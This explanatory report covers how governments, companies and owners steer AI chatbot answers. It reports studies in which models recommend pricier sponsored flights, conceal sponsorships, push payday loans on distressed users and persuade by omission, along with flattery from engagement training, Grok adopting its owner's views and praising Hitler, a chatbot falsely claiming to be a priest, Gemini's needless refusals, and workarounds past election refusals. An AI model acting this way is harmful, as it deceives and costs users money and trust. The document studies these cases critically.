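The advocacy groups object mainly on constitutional grounds. They compare the policy to a federal agency announcing that newspapers implicitly promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning. Almost everyone would call that censorship. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies exercise protected expression when they choose which posts to show, and that the government may not decide "the right balance of private expression". The groups apply this ruling to AI developers, who also choose what their products convey. They concede that the government may well be free to set such terms for models it buys.

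Some critics are on the free-market right. Purnell and Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), support federal action against the growing patchwork of state AI laws but oppose "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

The best reply is that the FTC is regulating concealment rather than opinion. Moriarty, though critical of the statement, reads its legal analysis as applying to claims about AI models, not to what the models themselves say. On this reading, a company may build a chatbot with left-wing views as long as it doesn't expressly or implicitly promise otherwise. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), expects the FTC to make a similar defense, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

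The newspaper comparison is weaker against this reply, since an agency could punish a newspaper for lying to subscribers about what they were buying without judging its articles. But the reply works only if companies have a realistic way to disclose. The FTC has not said what a sufficient disclosure would contain, and the advocacy groups object that a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which few companies would agree was true. A company that can't tell how much disclosure is enough may find it safer to change the answers, in which case the rule would influence content even though it only mentions honesty.

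The FTC's examples add to this worry. It warns about "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". The advocacy groups trace the statement to the 2025 order, which names critical race theory and systemic racism among the ideas it opposes. They point out that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The FTC currently has no commissioners from the opposing party who might object to selective enforcement.

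The groups prefer a requirement to publish system prompts. These prompts already exist, so a company would not have to characterize its own beliefs. The 2025 order already lets suppliers disclose them to show that they are being open about ideological judgments. In a study the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. A publication requirement would have exposed OpenAI's hidden instructions to GPT-4o. But it would miss anything a developer taught the model in post-training, so a company could hide a slant there.

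### A disputed question about slavery

A rule against hidden slant and a rule that imposes a slant can have similar wording. The difference is easier to see with a question that divides historians, such as how much slavery contributed to the wealth of the United States. Some consider it central to the country's growth, while others think its contribution was real but much smaller.

Suppose one developer secretly tells its model to emphasize the high estimates, and another secretly tells its model to emphasize the low ones. An official enforcing a rule against hidden slant could treat both companies the same way, by looking for the instructions and requiring each company to disclose or remove them. The official would not have to decide which historians are right.

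Suppose a third developer has given its model no such instruction, and the model answers that slavery contributed substantially and that historians disagree about how much. An official complains that this answer is ideological. Because there is no hidden instruction, the complaint has to rest on the official's own view of what a neutral answer would be. If the company changes the answer to keep a contract or avoid a lawsuit, the government has imposed a slant.

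It is therefore better to judge an official's demand by its evidence and remedy than by the word "neutral". If a rule relies on evidence of concealment, and a company can comply by telling users the truth, historians can still settle the historical questions. The rule should also apply in the same way if the slant is reversed.

By this standard, Executive Order 14319 is only partly a rule against hidden slant. It bans intentionally building in judgments that users can't see, but its general neutrality requirement and list of unwelcome ideas also let officials object to the answer itself. The FTC's proposal is closer to a pure rule against concealment, but only if the FTC would also pursue a company that hid a slant in the administration's favour.

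### What is known about the effects

The government clearly has a motive and some power to influence chatbot answers, but it is much harder to show that these rules have changed any. A good audit would put the same questions to model versions from before and after the order, and compare government suppliers with companies that don't sell to the government. Without that comparison, an auditor could easily credit the order with a political shift that came from new training data or the owner's wishes. Nextgov, for example, attributes Grok's shift to Musk's beliefs, not to federal rules.

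Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes the White House as pressing companies to bring their products closer to conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality". A documented change by a company would be stronger evidence than this account of pressure. Some companies run their own tests of political neutrality, but a good score would not show whether the company was responding to the government or to its customers. The memo doesn't require agencies to publish what suppliers tell them, so the public may not learn about changes made for federal buyers.

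Private requests from governments would be even harder to detect. In 2026 the Oversight Board filed freedom of information requests with 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had sought users' prompts or chatbots' replies, or had asked AI companies to make models produce, withhold or promote particular content or views. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, reports that all the requests were declined, though the agencies gave quite different reasons:

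| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Did not have the information or a relevant policy | All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of four in India, and Britain's Home Office and Ofcom |
| Cited commercial confidence and trade secrets, and refused again on appeal | India's Election Commission |
| Had no relevant policy, and would neither confirm nor deny holding the other information | London's Metropolitan Police |
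| Said the request would cost too much, then did not answer a narrower one | Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Gave no formal response | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, considers this a serious lack of transparency, but the refusals are not evidence of secret steering. Twelve of the 16 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, although an agency without a policy could still have made an informal request. The Election Commission's answer is more interesting because it claimed exemptions instead of denying that it had information, but that doesn't show what it held or whether it had asked for anything.

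The companies could themselves disclose any pressure from democratic governments over chatbot answers. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with. OpenAI also has a published policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, which says it may inform the affected users. Asare-Kyei found almost no information from either company about the substance of its dealings with governments.

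## Companies with something to sell: advertising, shopping and consumer finance

A company can change how its chatbot answers without anyone's permission, and it has a financial reason to. It may want to sell advertising, take a cut of what users buy, or keep them coming back. This doesn't have to hurt users. Someone shopping for a tent may be glad to hear about a good one, even if someone paid for the mention. Users lose out when the answer that earns the company the most isn't the one that suits them best.

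This conflict of interest is easy to see in consumer finance (the loans, credit cards, insurance and investments sold to households). Banks and insurers often pay a commission to whoever sends them a customer. Suppose a borrower asks a chatbot where to borrow $10,000 for five years. One lender charges 10% interest and pays no commission. Another charges 14% and pays the chatbot's owner $200 per customer. The second loan costs the borrower about $1,200 more in interest, but recommending it earns the owner $200. The borrower would probably never find out, because the money would arrive as promised.

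### How a payment could reach an answer

The simplest arrangement is a labelled ad beside the answer. A separate program picks the ad, so the company doesn't have to change the model. With paid ranking, the company moves paying sellers up the list of products that the chatbot shows or reads. The model may then recommend a sponsor's product even though nothing in its instructions indicates that somebody paid. Sponsored text goes further, because the model itself writes the promotion into its answer. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that does this with ads personalized to each user.

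A company can also profit without an advertiser by training its model for engagement, which means rewarding replies that keep people talking or bring them back. Or it can have the model suggest the company's own products, such as a travel search or coding tool, ahead of a rival's.

Some advertisers have begun to aim ads at software that shops for people. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that feed ads to AI agents through the tools the agents use. The person who gets the product might never see the ad.

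### What the companies do now

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with some American adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

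ChatGPT's ads sit below the answer in a box marked "Sponsored". Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what the user wants over several messages, then auctions the ad space. The conversation therefore influences which ad appears, but OpenAI promises that the ad does not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it says "remain independent and unbiased".

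Newer ad formats bring the advertiser closer to the conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user can click an ad and chat with an agent sponsored by a business. OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversations, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* ("ChatGPT ads go beyond banners to become conversational"). In October the company added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tries to keep ads out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable users.

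Other companies have chosen different arrangements:

- **Google** shows ads above, below and in some countries inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. It draws them from ordinary search and shopping campaigns, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) adds that Google uses the text of the generated answer, as well as the user's question, to choose them.
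- **Meta** offers a shopping mode in its assistant and personalizes ads across its apps. It can therefore profit from a conversation without placing an ad in it.
- **xAI** belongs to the same group as the social network X. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, though an announcement is weaker evidence than a working product.
- **Anthropic** keeps Claude free of ads and advertised the fact during the Super Bowl, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. This removes one motive for steering. Anthropic still sells subscriptions and products of its own, which it could have Claude recommend.

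*Monetizing Intelligence* reports that US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

### How far outsiders can check OpenAI's promise

Anyone can see whether an ad is labeled and sits outside the answer, but people outside OpenAI can't see all the reward signals it used in training or how the search system ranks the pages that ChatGPT reads. OpenAI is developing checks with two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, but these cover brand suitability, meaning whether an advertiser would be comfortable with the conversation around its ad. They would not show whether the advertiser's payments had changed the answer.

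Asking the same shopping questions on a free account with ads and a paid account without them would be an imperfect test of advertising's influence. As *Monetizing Intelligence* points out, the company also decides how capable a model to give each plan, so the answers could differ even if advertising had no effect.

A better test would be to record how often ChatGPT recommends 50 brands before and after they start buying ads, and compare them with 50 similar brands that never do. If ChatGPT recommended only the advertisers more often, that would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because a brand that starts advertising in ChatGPT has probably also bought publicity elsewhere, which may have influenced the model too. The test would also miss any favouritism towards OpenAI's own products.

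### Twenty-three models and a sponsored flight

Researchers don't need inside access to study how a model behaves when asked to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the main experiment, the model acted as an assistant for a flight-booking website, and a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could choose between two similar flights, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another costing $500 to $699.

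The researchers wrote the incentive into the system prompt themselves. In one version, they told the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". They made this a suggestion rather than a strict order to see what each model would do with some freedom. The results therefore measure how readily a model follows a commercial request from the business using it, and are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or any airline has made such a request in a real product.

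Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

The flight choice was the first of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues identified. They derived these from rules of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, and from American advertising law. They tested the first five with flights and the last two with other services:

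| Conflict | What the model could do for the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, one sponsored | Recommend the dearer, sponsored one | 18 of 23 did so more than half the time |
| The customer has already chosen a cheaper airline | Bring up the sponsor anyway | Grok 4.1 Fast always did, GPT-5.1 did in 88% of trials |
| The model describes both products | Lie, or praise the sponsor more | No false facts found; Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsor more about 95% of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
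| The customer might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Leave out the sponsorship | 65% on average, and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, its price | Leave out the price | 21% on average, mostly older models |
| The model can solve a maths problem itself | Promote a paid study service | Every model solved the problem; Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a service in 47% of replies, GPT-5.1 in none |
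| The sponsor's product may harm the customer | Suggest a payday lender | Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did; the other models shown did at least 60% of the time |

No model was best on everything. Claude was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsor, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

The models' behavior is harder to defend in the second experiment than in the first. One could argue that they were only following instructions, since a booking website is allowed to promote its partners and OpenAI's published rules give an operator's instructions priority over a user's. In half of the first experiment's setups, the researchers also told the model to name a flight and add nothing else, so it could not mention the cheaper flight or the sponsorship. In the second experiment, the customer had already picked an airline and the model's replies were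 unrestricted, yet it usually brought up the sponsor without disclosing the payment.

### Richer customers and the extra cost

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They had to infer wealth from details such as the customer's job as a neurosurgeon or a warehouse worker. Some of the gap may reflect the reason for the trip, because the wealthy customers were going to a concert, a retreat or a holiday, while the poorer ones had family or work emergencies.

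A second version gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth and for the website's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Log-odds express a probability as a number that can take any value. α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor. β measures how much that tendency falls as the price difference grows relative to the customer's wealth. For example, a $750 difference is everything a customer with $750 has, but less than half a percent of the wealth of one with $200,000. γ measures how strongly the model responds to the company's commission. Most of the models had a high basic tendency to recommend the sponsor and some sensitivity to the customer's wealth, but they responded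 less consistently to the commission.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate at which GPT-3.5 favoured sponsors by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model followed a request to favour sponsors, but the amount the company would earn had little effect, so a company that wanted to push its most profitable products would have to name them.

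The cost to customers is easy to estimate. Take $600 for the cheaper flight and $1,350 for the sponsored one, roughly the middle of each range. (Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, though at these prices it costs 2.25 times as much.) The difference is $750. If every customer takes the model's advice, and the model would otherwise have picked the cheaper flight, the average extra cost per customer is:

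- **Grok 4.1 Fast:** 0.83 × $750, or about $620
- **GPT-5.1:** 0.50 × $750, or $375
- **Claude 4.5 Opus:** 0.28 × $750, or $210

If only half the customers follow the advice, these figures halve. Many people would presumably check another website before paying $1,350.

Some models recommended the expensive flight even to customers who could not afford it. The average rate was 21% when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket and 32% when the customer could afford neither.

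### How well the flight results hold up

Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, running each experiment 100 times per model. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The basic finding therefore extends beyond the original 23 models.

The exact percentages are less reliable, because both studies used an AI model to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three AI models classify the same 1,000 replies, the shares counted as recommending the sponsor were 47%, 65% and 71%. The results varied even more on whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship, so the high rates of concealment in the original study are especially uncertain.

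Maier and colleagues also report that their estimate of α for GPT-3.5 came within five points of the original, 0.81 against 0.86, but they seem to have compared log-odds with a probability. The original figures must be probabilities, because Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of 0.00 and never recommended the sponsor in that test, whereas log-odds of zero would mean it did so half the time. Converted to a probability, Maier and colleagues' 0.81 is 69%, which is 17 points below the original estimate.

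Telling a model to put the customer first does not reliably stop it from recommending the sponsor. When the system prompt said to act only in the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often in nearly every setup. GPT-4o's rate fell in the later study, but only from 45% to 26%.

Customers had more success when they wrote the instruction themselves. Asking for a neutral comparison table reduced sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% on the open-weight models. Much of that drop probably came from another part of the same request, which told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking only for the cheapest flight, without a table, reduced the rate to 2.4%. Both methods work only for customers who suspect a problem and know what to ask for.

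### What nearly tripled in the book experiment

These studies measured what models recommend, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people then choose. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five frontier models.

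| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

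The share of people who chose a sponsored book nearly tripled, from 22.4% with the search page to 61.2% with the persuading chatbot. That comparison changes both the format and the sales talk. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the sales talk, which more than doubled the share. Switching from search to chat alone raised the share by only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance.

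When the researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups.

The chatbots persuaded people mostly by leaving things out. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they added doubts and caveats when describing the alternatives. They rarely made false claims, so a fact-checker who read only the description of the sponsored book would have found little to correct.

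The weak effect of the labels is less certain than the other results. The researchers ran the version without labels in January and the version with them in February, on separately recruited people. The 5.7-point difference between the two versions was too small to be statistically reliable, but that doesn't prove that labels have no effect.

The stakes were also low. Participants expected to get the book free, and the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because the researchers had picked them at random. People might resist more if they were spending $1,350 of their own money. But a real advertiser would target the people most likely to want its product, which could make persuasion more effective.

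OpenAI's ordinary ads are more like the experiment's search page than its persuading chatbot, because the model doesn't promote the product. Sponsored Agents are closer to the version of the chatbot with labels, but a person who clicks on a mattress company's ad knows whose agent they are talking to, while the experiment's participants thought they were getting help from the shop's general assistant.

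### Loans and people short of money

Wu and colleagues' payday-loan test involved higher stakes than recommending books. They told each model to promote two lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday loans are small, short-term and very expensive. One imaginary user was a few hundred dollars short on rent, another couldn't pay for a brother's insulin, and a third had gambled away their savings. GPT-5.1 suggested a lender 71% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning did so every time.

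Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of replies. The prompt let the model decide whether promoting them would help the user, so it could refuse and still follow its instructions. Obedience is therefore a weaker excuse for the other models' behaviour here than it was with the flights.

Maier and colleagues report a more dramatic figure for their two older OpenAI models, which they say promoted payday lenders in 200 of 200 trials. But they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so advice to avoid payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated that fewer than 2% of replies were miscounted this way. That sample is too small to support the estimate, since the true rate could be as high as 10% even if all 30 were counted correctly. Most of the replies may well have recommended a lender, but the study doesn't establish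 that all of them did.

The models tend not to recommend expensive flights to poorer customers, but this offers little protection against payday loans. Unlike airlines, which earn most from people with money to spend, payday lenders earn from people who have run out of it. A model that matches products to a customer's circumstances could easily recommend a payday loan to someone who can't pay the rent.

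In both studies the researchers chose the lenders and wrote the instruction, so neither shows a deployed chatbot steering anyone into credit. To test for this, investigators could pose as borrowers with different incomes, ask a real chatbot for help, and compare its suggestions with the cheapest loans each borrower could get. They would also need to know which lenders paid the chatbot's owner.

Older websites show that the motive to favor paying companies is real. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that rankings on LendEDU, a site for comparing financial products, looked objective but depended on what companies paid. A chatbot could do the same with less visible evidence, because it can recommend one loan without showing a ranking.

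Financial products are also reaching chatbots. Intuit announced in November 2025 that it would bring its apps into ChatGPT, including Credit Karma, which earns commissions when people take out cards and loans it suggests. A commission gives a service a motive to skew its advice, but the advice may still be good.

The law is stricter about investments than about most shopping. American investment advisers must act in their clients' interests, even when the adviser is a computer program. That duty may not apply to a general chatbot whose owner has not registered as an adviser. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extra rules on conflicts of interest in software that guides investors, but withdrew them in June 2025.

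### Flattery as a way to keep customers

A company can also earn more by making its chatbot pleasant. This could make the chatbot flattering even if no one at the company intended it. A developer rewards replies that users rate highly, or versions of the model that people return to more often. Some users like agreement and praise, so flattering replies score well and training makes them more common. The company sees satisfied users and has little reason to look for a problem.

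Advertising could strengthen this incentive. The company pays for the computing power behind each free user's messages, and without ads those messages bring in nothing directly. With ads, a longer conversation can cover its own cost. But advertisers pay most to reach people who are about to buy something. A company that cared only about ad revenue might therefore prefer a short conversation about mattresses to an hour of praise for someone's poetry, which offers few chances to sell.

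The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 only partly fits this mechanism. User ratings contributed to the flattery, but the update came nine months before the ads, and OpenAI probably would not have withdrawn it so quickly if it had wanted the effect. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. An internal target for conversation length would contradict that statement, but flattering answers alone would not, since a model can learn to flatter from ratings that the company collected for other reasons.

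### Would lost trust cost more than steering earns?

The main argument against the commercial scenario is that it would be bad business. People use a chatbot because they believe its answers, and they can easily switch to another. If a company sold influence over its answers and people found out, it could lose customers worth far more than the extra revenue. According to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers*, an anonymous guide on chatgptads-info.pages.dev, the AI search company Perplexity gave up advertising in February 2026 and cited trust as the reason. Anthropic evidently expects an ad-free product to attract customers.

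The numbers partly support this. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar per user. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so losing one would cancel out the ad revenue from about 240 average users.

*Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, however, points out that Google's search engine, Instagram and YouTube kept growing even as they filled up with ads and annoyed their users. OpenAI (2026) reported early in its pilot that ads had caused "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is the company's own measurement, and it concerns labelled ads, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to hidden ones.

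The argument also depends on people finding out. Suppose, for example, that hidden steering would earn a company an extra $2 per user each year, but exposure would drive away a quarter of users, each worth $40 over the coming years. That is an average loss of $10 per user, so steering would be profitable as long as the yearly chance of exposure stayed below 20%. Users are unlikely to raise that chance much by themselves, since only 15% of Salvi and colleagues' participants reported any bias when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent.

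Even full disclosure had a modest effect in that experiment. After the researchers explained what they had done, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuading chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group it fell by about 1 point, which could have been chance. People seemed to mind manipulation by a chatbot more than paid placement on a search page, but most stood by their choice. They might react differently if the product were an expensive loan.

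Exposure is more likely to come from inside the business. A company that sells influence over its answers has to tell the buyers what they are getting, and OpenAI has had more than 100,000 advertisers. A secret offer to even a small fraction of them would probably leak, and it could also bring a lawsuit under the FTC's theory of deception. Fear of losing trust is therefore a fairly good safeguard against secretly selling answers on a large scale. It is a weaker safeguard against favouring the company's own products or training for engagement, because a company can do either without telling anyone outside.

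## Owners and groups with a political, religious or cultural agenda

An ideological controller steers a model to make a political, religious or cultural view more common, whether or not this earns money. A company that wants sales holds back for fear of losing users' trust, but an owner with strong political views may accept losing some customers to spread those views. Four kinds of people might want to steer a model this way, and they differ greatly in how much of a model they have access to.

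| Who wants the change | Example | What they can reach | Control of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner with strong views | Elon Musk at xAI | Every stage, from training text to release | Yes |
| A movement with followers on a developer's staff | Effective altruists at Anthropic | Training rules, ratings and prompts, if managers agree or don't notice | Only as part of the company |
| A party, religious group or like-minded business with its own chatbot | Magisterium AI, which serves Catholics | The system prompt, the documents the chatbot searches, sometimes post-training | No, they adapt someone else's model |
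| Outside campaigners | Turning Point Action, a conservative group | Published text, and public pressure on the developer | No |

A party or church could hardly afford to train a frontier model, so it adapts an existing one. In the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo, the candidate Takahiro Anno ran an avatar that answered voters' questions from his manifesto. Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot, answers from a library of church documents. Both products have an obvious agenda, and people who choose a Catholic chatbot presumably want Catholic answers. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, was less open about its chatbot Arya. Arya's system prompt, which leaked in 2024, included instructions to believe that climate change is a scam and to keep the instructions secret.

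Groups that adapt a model also have less control over it than they may expect. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched a chatbot that played a priest, "Father Justin". It told users that it was a real priest and could absolve them, and within days the group made the character a layman.

### How xAI rewrote Grok's instructions in 2025

Musk founded xAI in 2023 after complaining that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. Changes to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, are the best evidence of an owner's influence on a frontier model.

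In February 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that an update to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who it said had not absorbed xAI's culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. xAI again blamed an employee acting alone and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

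If xAI's explanations are accurate, individual employees could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users, which would make them controllers too. But one of the changes protected Musk, the company's owner, and the other repeated one of his favourite themes. The public evidence doesn't show whether the employees guessed what he would like or the company was shifting the blame.

The changes that summer were more clearly connected to Musk. In June Grok replied to a user that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July the prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that when reporters tested that version on the same subject, it answered that the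 left had been associated with more violent incidents. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had also told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Two days after the change, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, Grok's answers then moved sharply to the left, but a new prompt reversed this within days. The new prompt, from 11 July, told Grok not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media. On 15 July xAI again allowed Grok to be politically incorrect.

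When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main political concerns, according to WBUR (2025).

### Grok looks up its owner's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. It did the same for a question about immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views*.

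The system prompt did not instruct Grok to do this, and on contentious topics it instructed Grok to find sources representing all sides. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, knowing that xAI had made it, looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It also said the old behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

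xAI's account is plausible because it fits the published prompt, although xAI could have encouraged the behaviour in post-training. If it is right, a model can favour its owner's views even when nobody has told it to. Something similar happened that November, when Grok 4.1 ranked Musk as the world's top human. Musk blamed users who had manipulated the chatbot.

### Why a change is better evidence than a lean

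Anecdotes about Grok are easy to cherry-pick, because Musk often complains about it and reporters write about the complaints that seem to have worked. The New York Times therefore tested Grok more systematically, using the developer interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. Its reporters repeated the questions with each system prompt that xAI had used at different times.

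By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

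This test recreated the old versions instead of observing them at the time, and it asked only 41 questions. Its strength is that the reporters changed only the prompt, so training data can't explain why the same model gave different answers.

A chatbot's standing political lean is much weaker evidence of steering by its owner than a shift toward the owner's views, because many things could have caused the lean without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok's answer to a question would move in Musk's preferred direction within a week 75% of the time if xAI was steering it, and 5% of the time if not. Seeing the answer move that way would multiply the odds of steering by 15. Now suppose that 90% of chatbots with progressive owners lean left, and so do 85% of all the others. Finding that a chatbot leans left would barely change the odds that its owner had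 arranged it.

This control was also imprecise, since a third of the answers moved left. A short instruction such as "be politically incorrect" is quick and easy to add, but the company cannot be sure how it will change the model's answers.

### Gemini's images of history

In the best-known case on the progressive side, in February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot responded to requests for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 with images of Black and Asian people in uniform. It also drew the American founders as people of various races and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for about six months.

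Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, gave two reasons for the failure. Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Google's explanation confirms that it deliberately steered Gemini toward more diverse pictures. It did not tell users that it was changing them. It had a commercial reason, since it has customers all over the world and image generators had tended to draw doctors as white men. It did not intend the absurd historical pictures, just as xAI presumably did not want Grok to praise Hitler. But Google chose the direction of the change, and critics were right to call that a value judgment. The episode is good evidence about one image feature in early 2024, but it can't show that Google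 slants Gemini's written answers about politics.

### Forcing models to choose in the 2026 midterms

On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American races. It used the developer interfaces, turned web search on and demanded a single name without hedging. It asked about each race three times. According to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), the results were as follows:

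| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Share of those choosing the Republican | 91.7% | 2.6% |

The models' picks mostly did not depend on how local voters leaned. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

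These figures exaggerate how strongly the models lean. A model that leans slightly toward one party's policies will pick that party almost every time if it must give one name. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the question, although Parikh got similar recommendations from them with simple workarounds.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) ("A study highlights the electoral biases of Elon Musk's chatbot") describes a test of 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, but Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is already in the trained model, while Grok's depends mostly on what it searches for and finds. With search on, Grok consulted a conservative Christian voter guide for 39% of its answers, Turning Point Action's site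 for 23% and X for 41%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

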